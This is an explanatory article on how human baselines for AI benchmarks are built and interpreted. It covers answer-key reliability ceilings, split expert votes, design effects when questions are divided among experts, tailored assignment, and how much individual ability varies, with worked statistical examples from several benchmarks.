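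BrainBench also does not show that AI is better than scientists in general at predicting experiments. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark covering the natural sciences, found large gaps in the accuracy of much newer models. Human experts' confidence indicated whether they were right, but the models' stated confidence did not. On BrainBench, confidence tracked accuracy for both people and models, but the researchers calculated the models' confidence from the difference in perplexity, whereas *SciPredict* asked the models to rate their own.

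### When the answer key is human judgement

No instrument measures how fluent a speaker sounds, so researchers ask people to rate fluency and treat the average rating as the correct answer. Any departure from that average counts as an error, so a system can't be shown to be better than the whole group of raters, though it can still be better than a single rater.

Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used 140 recordings of 90-second role-plays in English about a part-time job. About 80 trained raters had each scored every recording from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency. Uehara left out four native speakers and six recordings with missing audio, and built a system to score the remaining 130. The system combined measurements such as the share of time spent in silence with a language model's judgement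 of the transcript.

Uehara measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the speakers in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between two individual raters averaged only 0.39. The correlation between a single rater and the consensus averaged 0.62. The median was higher, at 0.73, because some raters with very low agreement pulled the average down. The system reached 0.82, higher than 81% of the raters, and the best rater reached 0.88. About 15 of the 80 raters did better than the system.

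To find out how high a perfect system could score, Uehara used a method from Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*. Uto treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of a rating, $\rho$, is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between speakers:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

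For one rater in Uehara's data, this is 0.371. Averaging over $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$, which raises the reliability to

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

With 80 raters, that gives $\rho_k = 0.979$. A system that predicted every true score exactly could reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{\rho_k}$, or 0.99, with the raters' averages, because those averages still contain a little error. A system with as much random error as one human rater would reach $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_k}$, or 0.60, close to the 0.62 that Uehara measured directly.

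The same formulas show what would happen with fewer raters:

| Raters per recording | Reliability of their average | Perfect system | System as good as one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

With only two raters per recording, even a perfect system could score no higher than 0.74, and Uehara's system, unchanged, would drop from 0.82 to about 0.61. Human judgement limits the measurable score here, but the limit depends on how many people contributed to the key and is far above what a single rater achieves.

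Uto checked the method on simulated essays, for which the true scores were known. When rating error was high, a perfect system agreed with the average of two raters at 0.89, and the formula predicted 0.90. The two raters agreed with each other at only 0.68. Researchers have often used agreement between two raters as the ceiling, but it is too low because both sets of scores contain the full error of a single rater.

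The method assumes that raters make independent errors. If most raters mark down a particular accent, averaging 80 of them won't remove the bias, and a system that ignored the accent would lose points for scoring fairly. As Uto notes, shared biases make the real limit lower than the calculated one. With a reliability of 0.98, another group of similar raters would reach nearly the same averages, but both groups could share the same bias.

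### Uncertain answer keys

Many answer keys use a majority vote instead of an average. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that experts can't score high on such a key if the voters were divided. They assume that a new expert agrees with the majority as often as the voters did. If every vote was 60 to 40, the expert should score about 60%, and the chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 questions right is about 1 in 60,000. If every vote was 90 to 10, that chance is 99%.

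They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists voted on whether each X-ray showed certain findings, such as an enlarged heart, and three others took the test. The three averaged 95% where the five were unanimous, and 63%, close to the prediction, where the five split three to two. A low expert score can therefore mean that the questions are unclear rather than that the experts are weak.

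Unclear questions also hide real differences between experts and models. When spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists scored 98% and the AI model Gemini 3 scored 72% on X-rays where opinion was unanimous. Where opinion was split, they scored 67% and 62%. A benchmark consisting mostly of split cases would have made the two look nearly equal. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, which requires several opinions on each question.

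They go too far, though, in concluding that the expected accuracy is 60% for people and machines alike. This holds only for a test-taker who answers like a randomly chosen expert. A system could instead learn which answer most experts prefer and always give that one. Suppose that 60% of all radiologists would see an enlarged heart in a certain kind of X-ray and 40% would not. The expected scores on such X-rays would then be:

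| Source of the answer key | Another radiologist | System that always gives the more popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 52% | 60% |
| Majority of 5 | 54% | 68% |
| Majority of 25 | 57% | 85% |
| Majority of all radiologists | 60% | 100% |

In the top row, two radiologists agree 52% of the time, because either both see an enlarged heart (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or neither does (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The system always reports an enlarged heart, so it agrees with 60% of radiologists. In every row, the system has a higher agreement rate than the radiologists because it is consistent.

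*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports the same effect in simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled examples with some randomness, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. Agreement was measured by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score where 1 is perfect. On new examples, the model scored 0.67 on average against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. The paper also cites 20 real systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators.

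Elangovan and colleagues reply that such small leads can arise by chance. At 60% agreement, a score on 100 questions will fall between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time. This is a fair warning about any single result, but chance can't explain an average advantage over 100 simulations. However, the AI models did not have this advantage on Elangovan and colleagues' X-rays. For the three findings reported in detail, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored 56% to 63% on the split cases, and the radiologists scored 62% to 67%.

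All of these calculations treat disagreement as noise around one right answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that people may disagree because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. Further tests can often settle who read an X-ray correctly, but there may be no right answer about whether a joke is funny. In that case, "correct" would only mean matching average opinion, and a calculated maximum of 0.99 would limit how well a system can predict that opinion.

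### Four meanings of "ceiling"

When researchers write about a ceiling, they may mean the average human score, the best human score, the limit that errors in the answer key impose, or a perfect score. These can be far apart:

| | Speech scoring | BrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.62 | 63.4% |
| *AI system (average of 15 models for BrainBench)* | *0.82* | *81.4%* |
| Best human | 0.88 | Unknown |
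| Limit set by errors in the key | About 0.99 | Unknown |
| Perfect score | 1 | 100% |

Uehara's title describes a system that "beats the single-human ceiling", where the ceiling is the average rater's score. The claim is accurate, but at least half of the 80 raters also beat that score, so it is not an upper bound.

Errors in the answer key limit the score of anyone who gives the right answers. If the key to a 100-question test contains five mistakes, a test-taker who knows everything scores 95. But a system that has learned the same mistakes, such as the BoolQ key's wrong answer about shower gel, can score higher, so the only strict upper bound is a perfect score. The limit from errors is still worth estimating, because a score above it suggests that a system has learned the key's mistakes or been lucky.

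The choice of ceiling can also change whether a system seems to match human raters. Uto compared two AI systems with human raters on a well-known set of student essays, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. BERT reached 0.752, almost the same as the 0.754 agreement between pairs of human raters. But a system with as much error as one human rater should reach 0.805 against the average of two raters, so BERT was not yet as good as a rater. A stronger system, NPCR, reached 0.817, although its target scores were slightly different. Errors in the key limited agreement to 0.926, well above both systems' scores.

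### What an anchor is for

A human score can serve as a reference point that gives other scores meaning, even if it is not a limit. Romero and colleagues compare human reference points to the freezing and boiling points of water, which people used to define a temperature scale because they were familiar. The boiling point is useful even though many things are hotter than boiling water. Water also boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so the reference point is only valid at a stated air pressure. Similarly, a human score is only valid for the people and conditions that produced it.

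The word "anchor" has two other meanings that can cause confusion. Anchoring bias is people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen. A reader who sees "human: 70%" may guess that the best possible AI score is not much higher, which is a risk of printing any human score. In educational testing, anchor items are questions that appear in two versions of a test so that testers can put both sets of results on the same scale. A human baseline does not link two benchmarks this way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* shows human and AI scores on six benchmarks in one chart but warns readers to compare them only within each benchmark.

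A human score can show that a benchmark's questions have answers people can find. If every AI system scores 10%, the questions may be hard or broken, but if people score 90% on the same questions, most of them must be sound. A low human score doesn't prove that the questions are broken. On BrainBench, the experts scored only 13 points above guessing, but the models scored much higher.

Human scores also indicate how hard a task is for people, but they can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI systems. On AppSci-Bench, the scores of people and of the AI agent had a correlation of about 0.81 across tasks. Part of this may be because the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which the participants were also allowed to use. On BrainBench, where people worked without AI, the correlation between which questions people found hard and which ones models found hard was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between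 one model and another. Only about five people answered each question, which makes the human figure noisy, so the true correlation between people and models is probably higher than 0.15. Even so, the experts' results were of little help in predicting which questions the models would get wrong.

The most useful reference points mark a level that matters for a decision. Exam boards often have two people score each essay. If a board wants to replace one of them with a program, it needs to know whether the program is as accurate as a single rater. The program does not have to be perfect or match the best rater in the country.

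A human baseline can be useful without being an upper bound, but mistaking it for one does damage. Richie and colleagues describe how Hill and colleagues (2015) set aside existing tests of word similarity and paid for a new set of human ratings because AI systems had reached the level of agreement between human annotators. If that level was not a limit, the old tests could still have measured further progress.

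A more practical weakness is that an anchor is lost when a harder benchmark replaces the old one, because people then have to take the new test too. Romero and colleagues propose to rate the difficulty of each question by the share of the world's population, $p$, who would answer it correctly:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. An AI system's level would then mean the same thing on every benchmark. But no test has sampled the whole world, so the researchers had a language model estimate $p$ from the results of smaller groups. They report small errors when predicting a full sample's results from some of its subgroups. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the estimates are right for people who haven't been tested.

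A system that is clearly worse than a person can still improve that person's work, so a human score is not a minimum for usefulness either. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises the habit of judging AI systems mainly by whether they beat people working alone. Suppose someone gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a system gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, 27 where only the person was right and 7 where only the system was. If the person rechecks those 34 and always finds the right answer, their score rises from 90 to 97. If the system had instead made the same mistakes on all 10 questions the person got wrong, the score would stay at 90, however well the system did on the others.

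## What happens when the questions are divided among participants

Testing specialists on hard questions is expensive. Liu and colleagues paid their biologists $200 per task and allowed up to five hours for each. At that rate, a benchmark of 100 tasks would cost $20,000 if one person attempted each task, and $200,000 if ten people attempted all of them. Each of the ten would also have to work for up to 500 hours, or about three months full time. Few specialists would agree to that, and those who did might not be typical of their profession.

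Preparation adds to the cost. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their 24 specialists for a total of between 96 and 384 hours of reading. If all 24 had prepared for all eight research problems, the reading alone would have taken between 768 and 3,072 hours.

Researchers may also have spent most of their money before anyone takes the test. *SciPredict* has 405 questions that ask for the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Writing and checking them took 7,380 hours of expert work and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question.

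Researchers would have a reason to divide the questions even if they had unlimited money. The experiments in *SciPredict* come from 33 subfields, including plasma physics and animal behaviour. An ecologist could do little more than guess at the plasma questions, and those guesses would not measure what plasma physicists can do.

### How much uncertainty the division adds

When Ana, Ben, Carla and David divided eight questions among themselves, their pooled score was 50% or 75%, depending on who got which questions. With more people and questions, such differences become smaller, and statisticians can calculate their likely size.

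Suppose researchers choose $P$ people at random from a profession and give them $Q$ questions. They assign the questions at random, so that everyone gets the same number and each question gets one answer. Each answer, scored 1 or 0 as before, is a sum of four parts:

$$Y_{pq} = \mu + a_p + b_q + e_{pq}$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, the score that the whole profession would get on all questions of this kind.
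- $a_p$ is the person effect, which is positive for people who are better than average.
- $b_q$ is the question effect, which is positive for easy questions.
- $e_{pq}$ is the remainder. It includes lucky guesses and slips, but also the fact that one person happens to have worked on exactly the topic of one question.

The last three parts have variances (squared standard deviations) $V_p$, $V_q$ and $V_r$. $V_p$ measures how much people differ in true ability.

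The pooled score is the average of all $Q$ answers. Each person effect is present in every answer that person gave, so the score contains the average of only $P$ person effects, and this average has a variance of $V_p/P$. Each question effect and each remainder is present in just one answer, so their averages have variances of $V_q/Q$ and $V_r/Q$. Together:

$$\text{variance of the pooled score} = \frac{V_p}{P} + \frac{V_q + V_r}{Q}$$

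The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion underestimates the uncertainty here because it divides the whole variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, $p(1-p) = V_p + V_q + V_r$, by the number of answers. That is correct for $V_q$ and $V_r$, but $V_p$ should be divided by the number of people, which is usually much smaller.

### Ten experts and a hundred questions

If ten experts answer ten questions each and get 60 of the 100 right, the usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100} = 0.049$, or 4.9 percentage points.

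Now suppose that the experts' true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds of them would score between 45% and 75% on a very long test. Then $V_p$ is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The total variance is 0.24, which leaves 0.2175 for $V_q + V_r$, and the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0225}{10} + \frac{0.2175}{100}} = 0.067$$

or 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval widens from 50–70% to 47–73%. The variance has grown by a factor of 1.84, which is the design effect. In other words, the 100 answers are only as informative as 54 answers from 54 different people.

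If two experts had answered 50 questions each, the standard error would be 11.6 points and the interval would run from 37% to 83%. The usual formula would still give 4.9 points, because it does not include the number of people.

When each person answers $m$ questions, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\,\frac{V_p}{V_p + V_q + V_r}$$

The fraction is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people, here about 9%. Such a small share may look harmless, but the formula multiplies it by $m-1$:

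| Experts | Questions each | Design effect | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.09 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.38 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.84 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.78 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 5.59 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.28 | 15.7 |

Every row has 100 questions and 100 answers, so each takes about the same amount of expert time. The usual formula is right only in the top row. Miller's correction for reading-comprehension questions about the same passage works on the same principle, with passages in place of people, and it roughly tripled a standard error.

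Adding questions does little to fix the problem. If the ten experts answered 100 questions each instead of ten, for a total of 1,000 different questions, the standard error would fall from 6.7 to 5.0 points. It would not fall below 4.7 ($15/\sqrt{10}$) however many questions they answered. The usual formula would give 1.5 points for the 1,000 answers, less than a third of the correct 5.0.

Unequal workloads make the baseline less precise. Suppose one of the ten experts answers 55 of the original 100 questions and the other nine answer five each. The first term of the variance is $V_p$ multiplied by the sum of the squared shares, $0.55^2 + 9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.325$, compared with 0.1 for equal shares. Despite its ten participants, the baseline is about as precise as one with three who share the work equally, and its standard error is 9.7 points.

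These calculations also treat the 15-point spread as known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same few people, so the interval must be wider. With ten experts, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.26. With two experts it is 12.7, and the interval would cover everything from 0% to 100%.

If the claim is only about these 100 questions, $V_q$ drops out of the formula. $V_p$ also drops out if the claim is only about these ten people and they all answered the same number of questions. But a reader who sees "expert performance: 60%" is unlikely to read it as a claim about ten particular people.

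None of this makes division a bad way to estimate an average. If all ten experts answered all 100 questions, the variance would be

$$\frac{V_p}{P} + \frac{V_q}{Q} + \frac{V_r}{PQ}$$

If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points ($V_q = 0.04$), the standard error would be 5.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the divided version. Ten times as much work would reduce the error by only a fifth, because there would still be only ten people.

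The design effect adds little to a baseline's standard error when many participants each answer only a few questions. On BrainBench, 171 neuroscientists gave about six answers each. If their ability varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would rise only from 1.5 to 1.8 points.

### When differences between people can still be recovered

Researchers can still estimate $V_p$ when the questions are divided among participants, even if only one person answers each question. They need to assign the questions at random, give each person at least two, and record who answered what. The record can use codes instead of names.

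Suppose that the ten experts got 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 of their ten questions right. That makes 60 out of 100, as before. Part of the spread comes from luck and from the questions each person happened to get, and the rest from ability. Three steps separate them:

1. The variance between the ten personal scores is 0.0444, a standard deviation of 21 points.
2. The variance between the answers of the same person, averaged over the ten experts, is 0.222. A score based on ten answers would therefore have a variance of 0.222/10, or 0.0222, even if everyone were equally able.
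3. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves 0.0222 for true differences in ability. The square root is 0.149, so the estimated standard deviation is 14.9 points.

As a formula, with $s_B^2$ for the variance between personal scores and $s_W^2$ for the average variance within a person's answers:

$$\hat{V}_p = s_B^2 - \frac{s_W^2}{m}$$

This works because the questions are assigned at random. Some people will get easier questions than others, but only by chance, and the variation within each person's answers shows how large the effect of chance should be.

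Researchers who only want a correct standard error can skip the subtraction. They can treat each person's score as one observation and divide the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of people. Here that gives $21.1/\sqrt{10}$, or 6.7 points, the same as the longer calculation.

The estimate of 14.9 points is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from zero to roughly 36 points, so these data can't rule out that all ten experts are equally good, or that they differ greatly. When personal scores vary less than chance alone would predict, the formula gives a negative variance, which researchers usually report as zero.

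Knowing the spread of the group also isn't enough to determine how accurate each member is. In the example, half of the variance between personal scores is due to chance. For the expert who got 90%, the best estimate of true accuracy is therefore 75%, halfway between that score and the group's average.

There are three ways to lose $V_p$ altogether, and the simplest is to publish only the pooled score. If ten experts answer ten questions each and get 60 of the 100 right, each expert may have got six right, or six experts may have got everything right and four everything wrong. In the first case, the individual scores give no sign of any difference in ability, and in the second they differ about as much as they can, but the published score is the same. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) make a broader case for openness in *Position*, arguing that comparisons between people and AI can only be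 meaningful if human baselines become more rigorous and more transparent.

Another way is to give each person a single question. The usual standard error is then correct, as in the top row of the table, but each person's score is either 0% or 100%. With only one answer per person, researchers can't tell whether someone failed because they lacked ability or because the question was hard.

The last way is to match each person's questions to their speciality. This changes what the score means as well as its uncertainty.

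### Tailored assignment and the composite expert

If a polymer chemist gets eight out of ten polymer questions right and a neuroscientist gets four out of ten neuroscience questions right, the chemist may be the better scientist, or the polymer questions may be easier. If the questions had been assigned at random, the two sets would probably not have differed much in difficulty, and the typical difference could be calculated. But when each person answers questions from their own field, the gap between their scores combines differences in ability and difficulty, and no calculation can separate the two.

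If several specialists share a field, they can still be compared with one another. For example, if three polymer chemists divide 30 polymer questions at random, the three steps above will estimate how much polymer chemists differ, but the chemists still can't be compared with the neuroscientists.

Tailoring also changes whom the pooled score describes. Suppose two chemists each correctly answer 90% of the questions in their own half of the subject and 40% of those in the other half. Each would score 65% on the full test. If the researchers send every question to the right chemist, the pooled score is 90%, which is the score of a committee that passes each question to its best-qualified member. An AI system that scored 75% would do better than either chemist alone but worse than the committee.

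Real data from *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) show how large this effect can be. The paper tested AI models on multiple-choice questions about why a chemical effect occurs. Each question shows a molecule or reaction and offers four explanations, each based on a different part of the structure. Eight chemists each answered the same 600 questions. One of them, a faculty member with more than 15 years of experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, also marked which questions were outside his main research area.

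| | Questions | Chemist | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within his field | 340 | 94.1% | 70.6% |
| Outside his field | 260 | 42.3% | 84.6% |
| All | 600 | 71.7% | 76.7% |

With tailored assignment, this chemist would have answered only questions from the first row and scored 94% instead of 72%. If the researchers could find an equally strong person for each of the other fields, the pooled score would also be about 94%, and GPT-5.4 would be 17 points behind. In the fully crossed design, the eight chemists averaged 73.3%, and GPT-5.4 was three points ahead with the same answers.

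The chemist's 94% probably isn't due to easier questions. GPT-5.4 did worse on the questions in his field than on the others, so if anything they were harder, at least for the model. The other seven chemists' scores on the same 340 questions would be a better check, which a fully crossed design makes possible.

A bigger problem is that he marked questions as inside or outside his field while answering them. Someone who doesn't know an answer may be more likely to decide that the question belongs to another field, which would raise the score within the field and lower the score outside it. Any baseline that lets participants choose or skip questions has the same weakness.

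Chen and colleagues conclude from the comparison that GPT-5.4 scores high overall because of its broad knowledge, but is still worse than experts at identifying the main cause of a chemical effect. The figures fit that explanation, but they come from one chemist. They also suggest limits to human expertise, because the chemist, though experienced, got half as many right as the model on the 260 questions outside his field.

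Whether the committee or the single expert is the fairer comparison depends on what the AI system would replace. A drug company with specialists in every department can send each question to the right one, so a system that scores below the committee would be a step down. For a small laboratory with one chemist, the relevant comparison is the single expert's score on the whole set.

Even for the drug company, the pooled score is somewhat idealised. Benchmark researchers know which subfield each question belongs to and assign it accordingly. At the company, someone has to recognise what kind of problem they have and find the right colleague, and either step can go wrong. But specialists at work can consult each other, which baseline participants usually can't.

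### Experts matched to subfields

*SciPredict* tailors its human baseline in this way. The researchers recruited a group of experts separate from the people who wrote the questions. About three-quarters had doctorates, and each answered questions from their own subfields, first without and then with a summary of relevant background. The experts got about 20% right, and the 15 AI models got between 14% and 26%.

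The scores by field suggest that only one answer was counted for each question. The experts scored 23.15% in biology, 8.82% in chemistry and 26.00% in physics, which exactly match 47 correct answers out of 203, 9 out of 102 and 26 out of 100. These totals add up to 405, the number of questions in the benchmark. The published percentages for degrees, specialities and countries all fit a group of 39 people, which would mean about ten questions each. The group would consist of 19 biologists, 13 chemists and 7 physicists.

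If this reconstruction is right, the pooled score is 82 out of 405, or 20.2%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval from 16% to 24%. If specialists in the same field differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval is 15% to 25%, and if they differ by 15 points, it is 14% to 26%. The best model's 26% is outside the second interval and at the edge of the third, before allowing for uncertainty in the model's own score. How firmly one can say that the best model beat the experts therefore depends on how much specialists differ, which can't be determined from the pooled score.

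The physicists scored three times as high as the chemists, but this doesn't show that they are better at predicting experiments. Each group answered only questions from its own field, and the chemistry questions may be harder. The AI models answered all the questions and also did worst in chemistry on average, which suggests that difficulty explains at least part of the gap. The models' results can't show whether it explains all of the gap, because questions that are hard for models need not be equally hard for people.

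The matching also seems to have been looser than the paper describes. According to the paper, the experts answered questions within their area of active research. But its table of specialities includes zoology among the backgrounds of people matched to optics and to high-energy physics, and "digital technologies applied to education" among those of people matched to polymer chemistry. Some participants may have had a second speciality that the table doesn't connect with the first. But if a zoologist did answer questions about lasers, the 20% is lower than a committee would score if it always gave each question to the right member, and it isn't what a typical scientist would score on the full set either.

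The table lists several specialities for nearly every subfield, so several people probably shared each subfield's questions. If the researchers assigned the questions within a subfield at random and kept the individual records, they could still estimate how much specialists in that subfield differ. The estimate would be rough, because each person answered only about ten questions.

### A full set compared with tailored subsets

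*SciPredict* compares people and models on the same 405 questions, whereas some reports compare a model's score on a whole benchmark with people's scores on parts of it.

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about laboratory work. Test-takers have to select every correct statement from a list, with no partial credit. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that a score of 31% is above the median of expert biologists, who each answered a subset of the questions tailored to their speciality. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this figure to judge Beam, the company's first openly released model. Beam answered all 100 questions three times and averaged 61%, which the report describes as 30 points above the human reference.

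Reflection notes that the human figure does not cover the complete set, but subtracting one number from the other treats them as measures of the same thing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends using the same metrics and methods of analysis for people and models wherever possible. Here, the model's score is an average over questions, while the human figure is based on a median over people.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a test has 100 questions from three fields, and one specialist answers the questions in each:

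| Field | Questions | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70% |
| B | 20 | 30% |
| C | 20 | 20% |

The median of the three scores is 30%, but together the specialists answered 42 + 6 + 4 = 52 questions correctly, so the committee's score is 52%. A model that gets 45% on the full set is 15 points above the median specialist and 7 points below the committee. With other numbers, the committee could score below the median specialist.

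We can work out how badly the median could mislead in the real case. If every expert answered equally many questions and every question got equally many answers, the committee's score is the average of the personal scores. At least half of the experts scored below 31%, so for the average to reach Beam's 61%, the others would have to average more than 91%. Such a split is hard to believe, so Beam very probably did better than the committee too, though by an unknown margin. All 13 models in the report scored at least 48%, and for the committee to match the weakest of them, the better half of the experts would need to average about 66%.

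The same report contains a closer case. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions and the same kind of human reference, Beam scored 48.5%, and the experts' median was below 33%. The committee would match Beam if the better half of the experts averaged a little over 64%. Such a wide spread is possible, especially if each expert answered only a few questions. Beam outscored the typical expert's result on a tailored subset, but it is unclear whether it outscored the experts as a group.

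An expert who had to answer all 100 pathogen questions, most of them outside their speciality, would probably score lower than on the tailored subset. Beam's lead over a typical individual biologist on the full test is therefore likely to be more than 30 points.

A fairer comparison is possible without new human testing. Beam answered every question, so its score on each expert's subset can be calculated and compared with that expert's score. This would remove the effect of differences in difficulty between subsets, because Beam and the expert would be scored on the same questions.

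### A baseline from one expert

*FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether AI models understand sensor readings from industrial robots, such as the forces and joint positions recorded while a robot arm picks up a box. It has 69,691 questions on four levels. Its human baseline comes from a single robotics expert, who answered 60 questions from the first three levels: 13 about what the robot is doing, 37 about the effects of a fault or other event, and 10 about what would have happened if events had been different.

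The expert could use any analysis software but no language model for the answers, and spent two working days on the task, including the time needed to write a set of tools. The benchmark's own program scored the answers, with partial credit for some types of question. Five AI models received the same 60 questions:

| Level | Questions | Expert | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: State of the robot | 13 | 0.962 | 0.712 |
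| 2: Effects of an event | 37 | 0.980 | 0.662 |
| 3: Alternative events | 10 | 0.625 | 0.675 |

The expert's overall score was 0.917, with 49 of the 60 answers entirely correct.

The main purpose of this test was to find out whether the questions can be answered from the sensor data, and one person is enough for that. If a single expert gets nearly everything right on the first two levels, those questions are answerable, and missing information can't explain the models' low scores on them.

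*FactoryBench* goes further and concludes that "human experts" are capable of a much deeper understanding of machines than the models. Its evidence is one expert's score. In the variance formula, $P$ is 1, so the first term is the full $V_p$. If robotics experts differ by 15 points, this score could easily be 15 points above or below their average. The data can't show how much experts differ, because only one was tested. The usual formula gives a standard error of 5 points for 49 correct answers out of 60, but this only describes how precisely the test measured this one expert on questions of this kind.

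The expert's lead over the models on the first two levels, 25 and 32 points, is so large that an average expert with the same tools and time might well beat them too. But this expert also designed the tools, and people who know robots equally well may differ a good deal in how well they can do that.

The researchers lost the record of the expert's individual answers before publishing it. They have since released worked solutions to 102 questions, with the code behind each answer. An independent solver who had not seen the stored answers reproduced 19 of the 20 that were checked. This is further evidence that the questions are sound, but the researchers note that it does not measure human accuracy, because nobody scored the solutions against a separate answer key.

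The result on the third level is the hardest to interpret. The expert got only three of the ten questions entirely right and scored slightly below the model DeepSeek V3.2. *FactoryBench* attributes this to a lack of good tools for predicting what would have happened under different circumstances, which would hold back any expert. It could equally be a weakness of this particular expert, or bad luck, since the standard error on ten questions could be as large as 15 points. Testing a second expert would have taken two more days' work, and another score of about 0.6 would have made the first explanation more likely.

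## How much experts differ, and what cannot be claimed when this is not measured

Suppose two groups of experts take the same long test, and both have a pooled score of 60%. In the first group, everyone scores 60%. In the second, half score 90% and half score 30%. An AI model that scores 70% beats everyone in the first group but only half of the second.

The two groups differ in inter-individual variation, the spread in true ability, written $V_p$ in the variance model. Unless it is measured, we can infer little from a pooled score about how many experts a model beats. If all we know is that the experts average 60%, a model at 70% could beat anywhere from 14% to 100% of them. It would beat only 14% if the other 86% scored just above 70% and those it beat scored zero.

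That is an absurd group of experts, and knowing the standard deviation of their scores helps to rule it out. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the model must beat at least 31% of the experts, however their scores are distributed. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the model beats about 75% of them.

### What each claim requires

Papers and press releases compare models with experts in a few standard phrases, which need different evidence:

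| Claim | What researchers need to know | Everyone at 60% | Half at 90%, half at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the average expert | The mean and its standard error | True | True |
| Beats a typical expert | The median, and whether most experts are near it | True | No expert is typical |
| Beats most experts | The share of experts who score below the model | True | False |
| Beats the best expert | The top score, and how many people it was the best of | True | False |

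The last two columns are for a model that scores 70%. A pooled score is enough to estimate the mean, but its standard error depends on how much the experts differ, as the ten-expert example showed.

"Typical" usually suggests someone in the middle. When scores are roughly symmetrical and cluster around the centre, the mean and the median are close, so beating one is much like beating the other. In the second group, every expert is 30 points from the mean.

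Researchers who claim that a model beats the best expert need to report how many people they tested, because the top score rises with the size of the group. If experts average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will typically have a true ability of about 75%, the best of a hundred 85%, and the best of a thousand 92%. On average, the better of two randomly chosen people ranks at the 67th percentile of their population, and the best of three at the 75th. A model that beats a best-of-two or best-of-three baseline, like Jaffe and Sherburn's, has therefore beaten a fairly good specialist.

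### 1,729 people and 800 puzzles

Few baselines have enough participants to show how widely scores vary. One that does is for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that require no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

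In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave these puzzles to 1,729 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. One group worked on 400 "training" puzzles and another on 400 harder "evaluation" puzzles. Almost everyone received five randomly chosen puzzles and had three attempts at each. About ten people worked on each evaluation puzzle, so this is an overlapping design.

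The average success rate on the evaluation puzzles was 64.2%, but 33.8% of the participants solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had been equally able, each person would have had a 64.2% chance of solving a randomly chosen puzzle, so about 11% would have solved all five ($0.642^5$) and 0.6% none ($0.358^5$). This calculation holds even though some puzzles are much harder than others, because each person's five puzzles were drawn at random.

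The comparison assumes that everyone tried five puzzles, but 242 of the 946 participants in this group left early, after finishing about 2.4 puzzles on average. Extreme results are much more common when people try fewer puzzles, and someone who tries only one must solve either all or none. If equal numbers of dropouts had left after one, two, three and four puzzles, a group of equally able people would have included about 18% who solved every puzzle they tried and 4% who solved none.

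The reasons for leaving matter too, because someone who fails the first puzzle and gives up counts as having solved none, though they might have solved the next four. All of the roughly 158 people who solved nothing could have been dropouts of this kind.

Still, the dropouts can't explain both figures at once. About 478 people solved either everything or nothing. Even if all 242 dropouts were among them, that leaves 236 of the 704 people who finished, or 34%. If everyone had equal ability, the share would be 11.5%. The training puzzles show a similar pattern, though only 90 of 783 people dropped out of them. There, 40.1% solved everything they tried, compared with an expected 26%.

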